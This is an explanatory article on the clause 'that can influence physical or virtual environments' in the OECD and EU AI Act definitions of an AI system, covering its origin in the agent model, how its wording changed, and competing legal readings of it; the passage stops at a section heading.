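# "Influence physical or virtual environments": the closing clause of the OECD and EU definitions of an AI system

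## What does the clause say, and what is an "environment"?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and the European Union define an "AI system" in nearly the same words. Both definitions close by describing the system's outputs as ones "that can influence physical or virtual environments". "Environment" is a technical term from a textbook model of artificial agents, and the clause is hard to understand without knowing that model.

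The older text is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding, but member countries, and non-members that choose to adhere, agree to promote five principles for trustworthy AI and to follow five recommendations in their national policies. The OECD Council revised the Recommendation's definition of an AI system in November 2023.

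The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a binding law that governs how companies and public bodies develop AI systems, put them on the EU market and use them. It entered into force in August 2024, and its definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025, as have its bans on certain AI practices.

The European Commission notes in its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) that the Act applies only to systems that meet that definition. (General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have their own chapter.) The rules on AI systems don't cover a program outside the definition, however much harm it might do. Even a program that meets the definition may fall outside nearly all of these rules, because the bans, the high-risk regime and the transparency duties each cover a limited set of systems. The Commission expects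 the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

A wide definition is therefore less of a problem than it might seem, and the OECD reasons similarly. Its blog post *What is AI?* describes the revised definition as inclusive, covering systems from simple to complex, and adds that anyone applying it in a particular context may need further criteria to narrow it. The post also explains that governments defined "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is more tangible and more useful to policymakers.

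### The two definitions

The OECD defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" that has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The sentence then gives four examples of outputs (predictions, content, recommendations and decisions) and ends with the closing clause. A second sentence adds, "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment." Autonomy here is the degree to which a system can work without human involvement, and adaptiveness is its capacity to keep changing while in use.

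The EU definition puts all of this in one sentence. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, from its online edition of the Act, autonomy and adaptiveness come near the front: the system "is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". From the objectives onward, the wording is the OECD's. The Commission counts the closing clause as the last of seven elements.

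Neither text defines "environment". Article 3 of the Act contains sixty-eight definitions. Besides the definition of an AI system, two others use the word, each with a different meaning. A "serious incident" can consist of serious harm to "property or the environment", which means the natural environment. Testing in real-world conditions is testing outside a laboratory or "otherwise simulated environment", which means a test setting. The Recommendation also refers to "natural environments" and a "stable policy environment". A reader who relies on everyday English, or on the rest of either document, will not arrive at the meaning the drafters intended.

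### An agent and its surroundings

That meaning comes from computer science. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) defined an agent as anything one can regard as "perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through "effectors". Later editions replace "effectors" with "actuators", the word policy documents use. A person has eyes and ears as sensors, and hands, legs and a mouth as actuators. A robot has cameras and motors. Software receives keystrokes and files, and acts by showing something on a screen or sending data over a network, though it may have no physical sensors or actuators.

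The agent program sits between the sensors and actuators, taking in what the sensors deliver and picking an action. In Russell and Norvig's formula, an agent is this program plus an "architecture", the computer and attached equipment that runs the program, feeds it data and carries out its choices.

They expected some readers to object that a keyboard and a screen do not make up a real environment. They answered that the complexity of the agent's dealings with its environment matters more than whether the environment is "real" or "artificial". A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in the physical world, but its task is easy because the lighting is steady and it has only two possible actions, accept or reject. A program that flies a simulated Boeing 747 has a far harder task, even though its environment is software. The phrase "physical or virtual" in the closing clause fits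 this view, since an output may influence either kind of environment.

Almost anything can count as an agent in this sense. Russell and Norvig's examples include the square-root function of a calculator, which receives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. They also include a clock, which they call a degenerate agent because nothing outside affects what it does. Another textbook, in its section *Agents Situated in Environments*, applies the idea to things ranging from a thermostat to society itself. This breadth suits the textbooks' purpose. Russell and Norvig described the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and did not mean it to sort everything in the world into agents and non-agents. A legal definition, however, has to separate what it covers from what it doesn't. Wording taken from the agent model excludes very little, so most of the limits on scope have to come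 from other parts of the definition.

### The OECD's version

The model reached the OECD through an expert group of more than fifty people from government, business, trade unions, civil society and universities, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD published the group's work as *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, and that work informed the draft of the Recommendation. *The technical landscape*, a chapter of the OECD's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, sets out the group's scheme and credits Russell and Norvig's textbook for the underlying view.

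In the expert group's scheme, an AI system has three main elements. Sensors collect raw data from the environment. The "operational logic" uses that data and a set of objectives to produce an output. Actuators then "act to change the state of the environment". The outputs are recommendations, predictions or decisions "that can influence the state of the environment", an early form of the closing clause. In this scheme, outputs influence the environment through actuators. The definition in the Recommendation kept the output and the environment but does not mention actuators.

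The 2019 chapter also describes the environment as a space that a system can observe through sensors and influence through actuators. Real environments might be "physical, social, mental", and a system can usually observe them only in part. It can generally observe virtual environments, such as board games, in full. A program that plays Go has the whole board as its input, whereas a self-driving car has only what its cameras and sonars pick up.

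The OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum on the revised definition describes an environment slightly differently, as an "observable or partially observable space", physical or virtual, that a system perceives through data and sensor inputs and influences through actuators. It omits the earlier examples "social" and "mental", but environments still include those "describing aspects of human activity, such as biological signals or human behaviour". An environment can therefore include a person's heartbeat, purchases or driving. The same account appears in *AI Systems*, part of a handbook by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation.

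Under this definition, a system's environment is whatever that system takes in and can affect. The definition doesn't list places that count as environments or set a minimum size. The same street may therefore be the environment of a delivery robot but not of a chess program running in a house beside it.

### People as actuators

The OECD's account widens the clause most by allowing people to serve as sensors and actuators. The memorandum describes these as "either humans or components of machines or devices", and *How artificial intelligence works*, a short OECD explainer, likewise describes them as "either machines or people". A program can therefore influence its environment through a person's actions.

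The textbooks had already allowed for this. *Agents Situated in Environments* describes a "semi-autonomous" agent, which works with a human who may supply observations and carry out the task. In an example from an earlier edition, the agent consists of an expert system, which is a program that gives advice, and a person who perceives and acts.

The OECD's 2019 chapter gives four examples. It states who acts in only one of them, where a visually impaired user hears a description of the street and decides how to move. The other entries in the last column follow from the scheme.

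| System | Environment | Output | What carries the output into the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring program | Borrowers' repayments; who gets a loan | A credit score | Bank staff who approve or refuse the loan |
| Assistant for visually impaired people | The street around the user | An audio description of what is there | The user |
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program | The board | A proposed move | The software or person that plays the move |
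| Self-driving system | The road and the car's motion on it | A decision to brake or accelerate | The car's brakes and engine |

Credit scoring is the most awkward of the four. The system's objective is to judge creditworthiness. Its inputs are historical data on people's profiles and on whether they repaid their loans, plus a set of human-written rules. From these the system forms a model, which might be statistical, of how profiles relate to repayment. The scoring algorithm then uses the model to score an applicant. The OECD classes the score as a recommendation, with granting or denying the loan as the options.

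The environment in this process includes both whether borrowers are repaying, which informs the input, and who gets a loan, which the output affects. The two are connected because only people who receive loans can repay them or default. But the OECD's example leaves out a step between the score and the loan, in which someone at the bank or another piece of software acts on the score.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents, and traced most official definitions of an AI system to the OECD's work and, through it, to Russell and Norvig. The expert group states that an AI system consists of sensors, operational logic and actuators. Read strictly, that would exclude a program that only computes credit scores, since it has no actuator of its own.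 The expert group avoids this result by letting people count as actuators, so the program influences its environment through the bank clerk who approves or refuses the loan. Sun and colleagues object that this makes the "AI system" a hybrid of software and staff, which is probably not what most people understand by the term.

This is a weak argument that credit scoring might fall outside the definition. The OECD uses credit scoring as an example of an AI system, and the expert group allowed for human actuators from the start. The strict reading also depends on a list of components that appears in neither the Recommendation's definition nor Article 3(1). The argument is much stronger as a complaint about where the system ends, because if actuators are parts of the system and the clerk is an actuator, then the clerk is part of a "machine-based system".

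The clerk can also be treated as outside the system. Russell and Norvig count displaying a number as an action, so the bank's screen can be the actuator. The clerk is then part of the environment, which the memorandum says includes human behaviour, and the score influences that environment by changing what the clerk does. This reading fits the AI Act better. Article 3 separately names the people and organisations around a system, including the "provider", who develops it or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", who uses it under its own authority. A bank that runs a scoring program is a deployer, and nothing in Article 3 makes the clerk, as the bank's employee, a component of the system.

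The program satisfies the closing clause on either picture, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether it is an AI system. The choice matters more when someone has to decide who is at fault for a bad loan decision. The OECD deliberately kept liability out of its definition, leaving it to human actors and to the choices of each jurisdiction. Sun and colleagues accept this openness in a non-binding standard but see trouble when lawmakers use the same concepts in an act that assigns legal duties. They also find that later treatments tend to absorb the human role by describing such a system as AI with a low level of autonomy, which indicates how much the clerk does but not whether the clerk is part of the system. In their view, the OECD's 2024 diagram did not help, because it replaced the label "acting" with "influence", which, unlike an act, does not need anyone to perform it.

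## How did the wording change between 2019 and 2024?

The closing clause reached its present form in November 2023, after six earlier wordings in OECD and EU documents. The drafters changed where the sentence mentions influence, how it describes the environment, and whether an output influences that environment or only "can" influence it.

| Date | Text | Words about influence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | OECD expert group | "capable of influencing the Environment by making recommendations, predictions or decisions" |
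| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation | "influencing real or virtual environments" |
| April 2021 | European Commission's proposal for the AI Act | "influencing the environments they interact with" |
| December 2022 | Position of the Council of the EU | "influencing the environments with which the AI system interacts" |
| March 2023 | European Parliament, working draft | "influencing physical or virtual environments" |
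| June 2023 | European Parliament, adopted amendments | "that influence physical or virtual environments" |
| November 2023 | OECD Recommendation, revised | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| July 2024 | AI Act, as published | the same |

### The two OECD texts of 2019

The expert group's definition, which Sun and colleagues reprint, puts influence first. It describes a machine-based system "capable of influencing the Environment" through recommendations, predictions or decisions. According to the second sentence, the system does this by using data from machines or people to perceive "real and/or virtual environments", turning those perceptions into models, and using the models to work out options. So "real and/or virtual" originally described the environments a system perceives, while the environment it influences had no adjective.

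The Recommendation instead defined an AI system as one that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". It dropped the steps of perceiving and modelling, and moved the adjectives "real" and "virtual" to the environment that the outputs influence. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024), a history of the EU definition, suggests that the OECD probably named virtual environments to stress that AI is more than robots and that a system can have effects beyond the place where its hardware sits.

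Read literally, the new order also made the definition stricter. Under the expert group's text, a system only had to be "capable of" influencing the environment. In the Recommendation, "can" applied to making the outputs and "influencing" had no qualifier, so the outputs had to have some influence. The OECD probably didn't intend a stricter test, since its book on AI from the same year still described outputs as things "that can influence the state of the environment".

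### The EU drafts

The Commission proposes EU laws. The Council of the EU, made up of member states' ministers, and the elected Parliament then each adopt a position and negotiate a common text. For the AI Act, each of the three institutions had its own version of the clause.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 followed the outline of the OECD definition but replaced "real or virtual environments" with "the environments they interact with". Recital 6 of the proposal, as reproduced in the European Parliament's list of amendments, kept a similar distinction, referring to influence on the environment "be it in a physical or digital dimension". (A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps readers interpret a law but sets no rules.) The word "physical" therefore appeared in a public EU text two years before the Parliament used it, though paired with "digital".

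The Commission defined an AI system as "software", a singular noun, so "they" in "the environments they interact with" seems to refer to the outputs. The recital shows that the Commission meant the system. The Council of the EU corrected this small flaw by writing "with which the AI system interacts".

That change came at the end of a year and a half of negotiation between governments. According to the Council of the EU's cover note to the final compromise (2022), national officials discussed a fourth compromise text on 25 October and 8 November 2022. The member states' ambassadors then agreed unanimously on 18 November to send the final version to ministers unchanged. Trincado Castán dates the Council's position to 25 November, the date on the document, but ministers adopted it on 6 December, the date of the press release reproduced in the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act*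 (2022).

Both versions specified that the environment had to be one the system interacts with. This is close to the textbook model, in which an environment is always some agent's environment. The Parliament dropped this condition when it returned to the OECD's pattern and wrote "physical or virtual environments", without indicating whose environments.

Secondary works quote the Parliament's clause in two ways. Amendment 165, which the Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, has "that influence physical or virtual environments". Trincado Castán gives the clause as "influencing physical or virtual environments", probably from an earlier draft. Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act*, a post on a law firm's blog, quotes a compromise text dated 3 March 2023 that matches Trincado Castán's version word for word, including the singular "output" where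 the adopted amendment has "outputs". The difference between "that influence" and "influencing" barely affects the meaning, because neither version says "can influence". Anyone quoting the Parliament's position should still use "that influence".

The Parliament also rewrote recital 6 to explain the clause. It described environments as "the contexts in which the AI systems operate" and said that a system's outputs, which respond to its objectives based on inputs from that environment, influence the environment in turn, "even by merely introducing new information to it". The final Act moved this material to recital 12 and kept the sentence about contexts, but it left out the remark about new information, which had been the Parliament's clearest indication of how little influence it thought the clause required.

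Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. A consolidated draft of January 2024, which Trincado Castán quotes, already contained the current closing clause. The European Parliament (2024) replaced its June 2023 amendments with its first-reading position of 13 March 2024. The Act, published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, refers to outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments" (European Union, 2024). The word "can" came from the OECD and had not appeared there in any of the EU's own earlier versions.

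### The OECD's edits of November 2023

The OECD's digital policy committee approved a revised definition on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November. Three weeks later the OECD published a blog post with the changes marked. The revision replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones and added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. It also described systems as inferring "how to generate outputs" rather than simply making predictions. In the closing clause, "real" became "physical" and "influencing" became "that can influence".

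The OECD gave two reasons for changing "real" to "physical". The first is that contrasting "real" with "virtual" wrongly implies that virtual environments are not real. A trading platform, for example, exists only in software, but people lose actual money on it. "Physical" makes the intended contrast without that implication.

The second reason was to match other texts. In the background note to the Recommendation, the OECD says it made the substitution "for clarity and alignment with other international processes". The blog post names the EU and Japan among those whose work the OECD wanted to match.

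The change to "can influence" has no comparable explanation. The background note lists five aims of the 2023 update, which cover objectives, input, generative AI, the word "physical" and systems that keep changing after deployment. None of them concerns "can". The blog post shows the edit in its marked-up text but does not explain it, and neither does a later OECD post that repeats the mark-up.

Grammar may partly explain the new "can" before "influence" in the revised sentence. The 2019 sentence had a "can" near the beginning, before "make predictions". The OECD had to remove it when it changed the verb to "infers", which describes something every AI system does. The OECD may have added the new "can" just to keep a word expressing ability somewhere in the definition.

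The OECD's 2019 expert group described the whole system as capable of influence, but it also described a system's outputs as "capable of influencing the state of the Environment". On this evidence, the 2023 edit looks more like a return to the expert group's idea than a new policy.

Trincado Castán quotes the revised OECD definition with "[can]" in square brackets, which he doesn't explain. This may be another hint that the word was unsettled, since negotiators often bracket words they haven't yet agreed on, and he may have copied a version from before the text was final. But writers also use brackets to mark their own insertions, and he quotes the same clause from the AI Act without them. The brackets are too little evidence to show that anyone disputed the word.

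The OECD's diagrams changed in a similar direction. Sun and colleagues note that the OECD combined the elements for acting and outcomes in 2022 to simplify the diagram, and that "influence" replaced "acting" in the 2024 version.

### Who borrowed from whom?

Sun and colleagues call the relationship between the two definitions a "bidirectional feedback loop". The OECD wrote its revision with the EU's negotiations in mind, and the EU then adopted most of the result. The description is fair for the definition as a whole, but which body influenced the other varies from word to word.

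The pattern of listing outputs and then their influence on an environment comes from the OECD. The Commission took it over in 2021, and in 2023 the Parliament deliberately moved closer to the original. The Parliament's recital 6 called for a definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on artificial intelligence". Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*, a report by a Brussels news agency, says that several political groups and industry bodies had asked for the OECD definition.

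Some of the revised OECD wording had first appeared in EU drafts. According to Trincado Castán, "content" came from the Commission's proposal, the idea that a system infers came from the Council's position, and "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical" came from the Parliament. The Parliament deleted "content" from its list of outputs, explaining in the recital that content counts as a kind of prediction. Trincado Castán suspects that it wanted to stay consistent with the OECD's 2019 list. Five months later the OECD added "content" to that list, and the EU put it back in its own.

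The origin of "physical or virtual" is harder to establish. The Parliament used the phrase in its draft of March 2023, eight months before the OECD adopted it, and the OECD has acknowledged that it wanted to match other texts. That suggests the OECD borrowed from the Parliament. But OECD countries had been discussing a revision since November 2022, and many of those countries belong to the EU, so the phrase could have passed from the OECD's unpublished papers to the Parliament.

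The second account fits rather well with a statement by Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members in charge of the bill. In the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, he said that its definition was "aligned with that of the OECD and other partners such as the US" (European Parliament, 2023). But the published OECD definition and the US statute both still had "real or virtual" and required "human-defined" objectives, and the Parliament's text differed from them on both points. Tudorache may have meant only a general likeness, or he may have known how the OECD was likely to revise its definition, since its revision made the same two changes. The public record doesn't show which he meant, and it establishes only that the Parliament published the changes first.

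"Can influence" is a clearer case, since the EU evidently copied it from the OECD's new text, along with the rest of the ending. No EU draft before November 2023 applied "can" to the influence, and the EU negotiators had the OECD's text for a month before they reached agreement. Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy, described the OECD's update in a headline at the time as meant "to inform EU's AI Act".

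The EU's word "can" comes from the OECD, so the OECD's understanding of it is relevant to interpreting the Act. But the OECD's explanatory memorandum appeared in 2024, after the negotiators had agreed on the clause. It is good evidence of what the OECD meant and weaker evidence of what EU lawmakers thought they were adopting.

### Versions in other laws and standards

Countries that copied the OECD definition before November 2023 have the older ending. The United States did so in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, where the definition includes decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". Congress also added a second sentence, based on the expert group's text, in which AI systems use machine and human inputs "to perceive real and virtual environments". The US statute thus includes both halves of the agent model, perception and influence, while the Recommendation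 had kept only influence.

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 used that statutory definition. The OECD dropped "real" nine days later, which left the American wording out of date, as Trincado Castán observes. The order has since been rescinded, but the statute still contains the 2019 phrase.

American states that legislated later used the newer wording. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, covers machine-based systems whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". A California law in force since January 2025 ends its definition of artificial intelligence with the same words but leaves out the list of example outputs. US federal and state law therefore describe the environment differently, though nothing indicates that the states meant to cover different systems.

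The Council of Europe also followed the OECD. Its draft AI convention of December 2023 contained a definition that Trincado Castán describes as identical to the OECD's. In the convention opened for signature in September 2024, the closing clause uses "may" instead of "can", so that outputs "may influence physical or virtual environments". This change is unlikely to alter the meaning, because "may" can express the same possibility as "can" in ordinary English and the rest of the definition stays very close to the OECD's.

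Some definitions omit the clause. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services define the technology by its ability to generate content such as text, pictures, audio and video, and do not refer to an environment. The international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, is a better comparison because its definition is closer to the OECD's. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. This definition has no influence clause, although both the OECD's text and the Commission's proposal had one when the standard came out in 2022.

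## What must an output do to satisfy the clause?

On the most plausible reading of the AI Act, any kind of output can satisfy the closing clause, provided it is able to affect an environment, whether directly or through a person. The Act does not state this outright. The reading is based on the wording of Article 3(1), recital 12 and most of the Commission guidelines, although paragraph 60 of the guidelines seems to require more.

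### Which words does the clause describe?

Article 3(1) refers to "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence" environments. Grammatically, "that can influence" could describe either "decisions" or "outputs".

If the clause describes only decisions, it narrows one of the four examples of outputs and sets no general condition for being an AI system. A system that only makes predictions would then meet the definition even if those predictions could not influence anything. If the clause describes outputs in general, predictions, content and recommendations must also be able to influence an environment.

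Recital 12 supports the second reading. It describes inference partly as the way a system arrives at its outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions, which can influence" environments. The comma after "decisions" closes the list of examples, so "which can influence" refers back to "outputs". In paragraph 60 of its guidelines, the European Commission also reads the article as saying that the system's "outputs" can influence an environment. A comma alone is weak evidence, especially in EU law, where all 24 language versions have equal authority. But this reading is also consistent with the OECD expert group's 2019 text, in which recommendations and predictions influenced the environment as well as decisions.

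The guidelines place the clause under two different elements of the definition. The sixth element is headed "Outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments", and paragraph 52 quotes the clause as part of it. The next seven paragraphs explain the kinds of output and hardly mention influence. Paragraph 60 then presents the clause as the seventh element, under the heading "Interaction with the environment". That three-sentence paragraph is the only one the Commission devotes to the clause.

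### Does "can" require an actual effect?

"Can" ordinarily expresses an ability. A smoke alarm can wake a household even if the house never catches fire. Likewise, an output can satisfy the clause without ever influencing anything, as long as it is able to. *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025), a post on the legal blog Privacy World, takes this view, saying that an output "must be capable of influencing" an environment.

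The timing of the Act's duties supports this reading. A provider must know whether a product is an AI system before putting it on the market, when its outputs have not yet influenced any customer. If the clause required an actual effect, a product would become an AI system only once somebody acted on its outputs. Its status would also depend on its users, so a program that warns of sepsis might be an AI system in one hospital but not in another where the doctors ignored it.

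*"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, similarly argues that for autonomy it is enough that the provider designed the system to operate autonomously, and that how anyone actually operates it is generally irrelevant. That argument relies on the word "designed", which the closing clause lacks, but the clause's "can" also concerns what a system is able to do.

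Paragraph 60 is harder to reconcile with this. The Commission writes there that AI systems "are not passive, but actively impact the environments in which they are deployed", which describes an actual effect. Privacy World says that an output must be capable of influence but, within a few lines, also refers to actual effect when it excludes from the definition any system that processes or visualises data "without influencing any outcome".

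The sentence in paragraph 60 makes more sense as a description of typical AI systems than as a test. The Commission introduces it by saying that the element serves to "emphasise" a fact about AI systems, which does not make that fact a condition. The guidelines are also non-binding, so they cannot replace the Act's "can influence" with "influence".

The definition also says that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Commission explains in paragraph 23 that "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system without it can still be an AI system. If "can influence" were equally optional, the closing clause would have no function, and the Commission would have no reason to count it among the seven elements. An output must therefore be able to influence an environment, but it does not have to actually do so.

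But whether an output can influence something depends on circumstances. A risk score stored in a file that nobody opens could influence a person who happened to read it, and on that basis nearly any output would qualify. Recital 12 supports a narrower approach. It describes environments as the contexts in which AI systems operate, so one could ask whether anyone or anything in the system's normal setting would receive the score. The Act's term "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends for the system, would suit that setting, but Article 3(1) doesn't mention it. The Commission doesn't say which circumstances count.

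### Can the influence pass through a person?

The OECD's explanatory memorandum uses a driver-assistance system to illustrate the kinds of output. The system might predict that a patch of pixels in its camera image is a pedestrian, recommend braking, or decide to apply the brakes.

With a decision to brake, the system itself changes the car's motion. A recommendation works only if the driver presses the pedal. A prediction must first reach the driver as a warning or go to another part of the software that turns it into a recommendation or a decision. All three can still affect whether the car stops.

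The definition makes sense only if indirect influence counts. It lists recommendations and decisions as separate kinds of output, and the Commission distinguishes them by whether a human comes in between. In its example in paragraph 57, a recruitment system suggests a candidate to hire. The suggestion is a recommendation because people evaluate it, but it would be a decision if the employer's system applied it automatically. If only direct influence counted, a recommendation could satisfy the clause only by becoming a decision, and listing the two separately would be pointless. The OECD also counts indirect influence, since it accepts people as actuators.

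The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a comparable problem in data-protection law in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* discusses. A credit agency had supplied a probability value, and a bank had decided whether to lend. The Court held that producing the value was itself automated decision-making if the bank "draws strongly on" it. The judgment interprets a different law and doesn't define AI systems, but it suggests that a provider would fail if it argued that its scores influence nothing because someone else takes the final decision. The closing clause also requires less than this strong reliance, since a score can influence a loan officer who gives it only a little weight.

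Neither the Act nor the guidelines limit how many steps may lie between an output and its effect. The final Act omits the Parliament's remark that merely introducing new information counts as influence, but this is weak evidence that the negotiators rejected the idea, because they may have considered it obvious or wanted a shorter recital.

The OECD and the Commission contradict each other on how much human involvement predictions need. In its memorandum, the OECD ranks decisions as the most autonomous kind of output and predictions as the least. In paragraph 54, the Commission writes that predictions "require the least human involvement", which would make them the most autonomous.

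The Commission's sentence also conflicts with its own paragraph 58, which describes a decision as producing an outcome "without any human intervention", so predictions can't require less human involvement than decisions do. Reading paragraph 54 as referring to calculating a prediction, rather than acting on it, wouldn't explain why predictions need the least involvement, because a program generates recommendations and text by itself too. The sentence is more likely a drafting mistake, though it remains in the July 2025 version. The OECD's order fits the braking example better. The disagreement doesn't affect the closing clause, because both bodies treat predictions as outputs that can influence an environment.

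### What is a physical or virtual environment?

The Commission gives a robot arm as its example of physical influence. For virtual environments it names "digital spaces, data flows, and software ecosystems".

A virtual effect can be confined to a single program. An email filter, which the guidelines use elsewhere to illustrate machine learning, has such an effect when it moves a message to the spam folder, even though nothing changes outside the mail software. The reference to data flows also covers an output whose only immediate effect is on the data another program receives. A fraud-detection system that sends a warning flag to a bank's payment software would qualify even if no employee ever saw the flag.

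Article 3(1) says "physical or virtual", so an effect on either is enough. Recital 12 has "physical and virtual environments", but a recital cannot add a condition to the article it explains. The recital's "and" is better understood as covering both sorts of environment than as requiring an effect on both, which would exclude the email filter.

Well before the Act, EU policy recognised that software can act without touching anything physical. CMS quotes a 2018 working definition under which AI systems could be "purely software-based, acting in the virtual world", with examples including voice assistants, search engines and image analysis software. "Acting" was used very broadly here, since an image analysis program may only report what a picture contains. The definition supports a broad reading of "virtual", although CMS cautions that it never became law and reflects the technology of its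 time.

### "Not passive"

The examples in paragraph 60 are a machine part and various kinds of software, but not people. In the OECD's account, an environment can include human behaviour, and an output can reach the environment through a person. The two accounts give the same result for a robot arm or an email filter, but different results for systems whose only effect is on what somebody knows or does.

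On the OECD's account, a program's output can influence an environment even if most people would call the program passive. For example, a program may only translate the letters it is given, but the reader may reply differently, pay a bill or go to an appointment because of the translation.

Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, repeats that AI systems are "active, not passive", but neither it nor the Commission describes a passive one. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission treats early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI systems, although a doctor has to act on their conclusions. It also uses the example of a company's virtual assistant that answers questions about documents. For paragraph 60 to be consistent with these examples, "not passive" has to include influencing people by informing them, even if the user takes all the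 action. This reading puts the Commission's position close to the OECD's.

The Commission's accounts of autonomy and inference also overlap with the closing clause, the last of the definition's seven elements. According to paragraph 19, the words about varying levels of autonomy underline a system's ability "to interact with its external environment", which is nearly the Commission's heading for the seventh element. Paragraph 15 describes inference as the capacity to generate outputs that can influence environments.

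Influence and autonomy are still not identical. A crane whose operator controls its every movement influences a physical environment when it moves a steel beam, but it lacks autonomy, which under the guidelines requires some independence from human control. It is much harder to think of a system that has autonomy and makes inferences but whose outputs could not influence anything.

### Who can settle the meaning?

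Article 96 of the Act required the Commission to write the guidelines, but they do not bind anyone. As the Commission says in paragraph 7, only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Questions usually reach the Court from national courts, which can suspend a case to ask how to read an EU law. The OECD's memorandum has even less legal weight in the EU. The OECD (2024) says on its page for the memorandum that its definition sets out what an AI system is "for purposes of the recommendation".

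The Commission could revise its own reading. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), it promised to update the guidelines as practical experience and new questions arose. No revised version had appeared by December 2026, and in October the Commission's *AI Act* web page still directed readers to the guidelines published in February 2025. The EU amended the Act itself in 2026. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the amendment addressed implementation problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national governance.

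The Court had not ruled on the definition by early December 2026 either. In late November, EU Law Radar, a website that follows cases at the EU courts, listed several AI disputes, none about Article 3(1). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two Bulgarian cases as the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI.

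One of the two cases is a dispute over mobile phone bills. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists seventeen questions on Article 86 of the Act and consumer law. The other, described in EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, is a Polish case about software that assigns judges at random, and it involves the Act only through a recital about AI in the courts. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, gave an opinion in March 2026, and the judgment was still pending in November.

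The other Bulgarian case comes closest to addressing the definition. A court-appointed expert prepared a report with software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", and the Sofia court asks whether such software is a "high-risk AI system". Only an AI system can be a high-risk one, so the judges could comment on Article 3(1) in their answer. They could also avoid the definition because, as EU Law Radar points out, the relevant high-risk category covers AI that assists a judicial authority, and a court-appointed expert is not one.

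## Does the clause exclude anything?

The closing clause excludes almost nothing. It could exclude a system whose outputs reach no person and no other machine, but such systems are hard to find, and the Commission guidelines do not name one. Some lawyers present the clause as a real limit on the AI Act, and a company that believes them might wrongly conclude that the Act doesn't cover its software.

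### The clause as a filter

*EU AI Act unpacked #23*, a guide to the Commission guidelines by the law firm Freshfields, states this view most plainly. It says that systems must "actively impact their operating environment" to come under the Act, and that passive systems without such an impact fall outside it. Privacy World similarly writes that interaction with an environment distinguishes AI from "purely passive or isolated software", and it excludes systems that only process or visualise data.

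Data protection specialists take a similar view. *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2025) treats every element of the definition except adaptiveness as essential, including influence on an environment. The paper describes an AI agent that books airline tickets as influencing a physical environment. The booking itself only changes an airline's records, and the physical effect comes later, when somebody boards the plane. The agent satisfies the clause on either description, so the example doesn't show what would fail it, and the clause could be essential and still exclude nothing in practice.

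The law firm Linklaters doubts that the clause adds anything. The firm's *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* says it is not clear what the Commission's idea of active impact means "beyond the system simply providing an output".

Weitzel (2025) goes further in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a review of one hundred definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. He thinks the clause probably describes all the listed outputs, as the OECD's unofficial Spanish translation suggests, but calls it "useless either way" because he can hardly imagine a system that would not meet it. He argues that every change in a computer's memory moves electrons on a piece of silicon, so only a machine that never changed, and therefore did not work, would fail.

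This argument goes too far. In the agent model, the environment lies outside the system, so a program that alters its own memory changes itself, not its environment. Similarly, a calculator with a broken screen may still add correctly, but its answers reach nobody. A weaker version of Weitzel's conclusion still holds, because people rarely build machines whose results stay inside them.

Groß (2025) argues in *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)* that ordinary software influences environments too, a narrower objection that is harder to answer. A conventional motion sensor affects how a robot moves, and a traditionally programmed opponent in a video game affects the game world. The clause therefore can't separate AI from other software, even if it excludes a few unusual machines.

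### Five systems outside the definition

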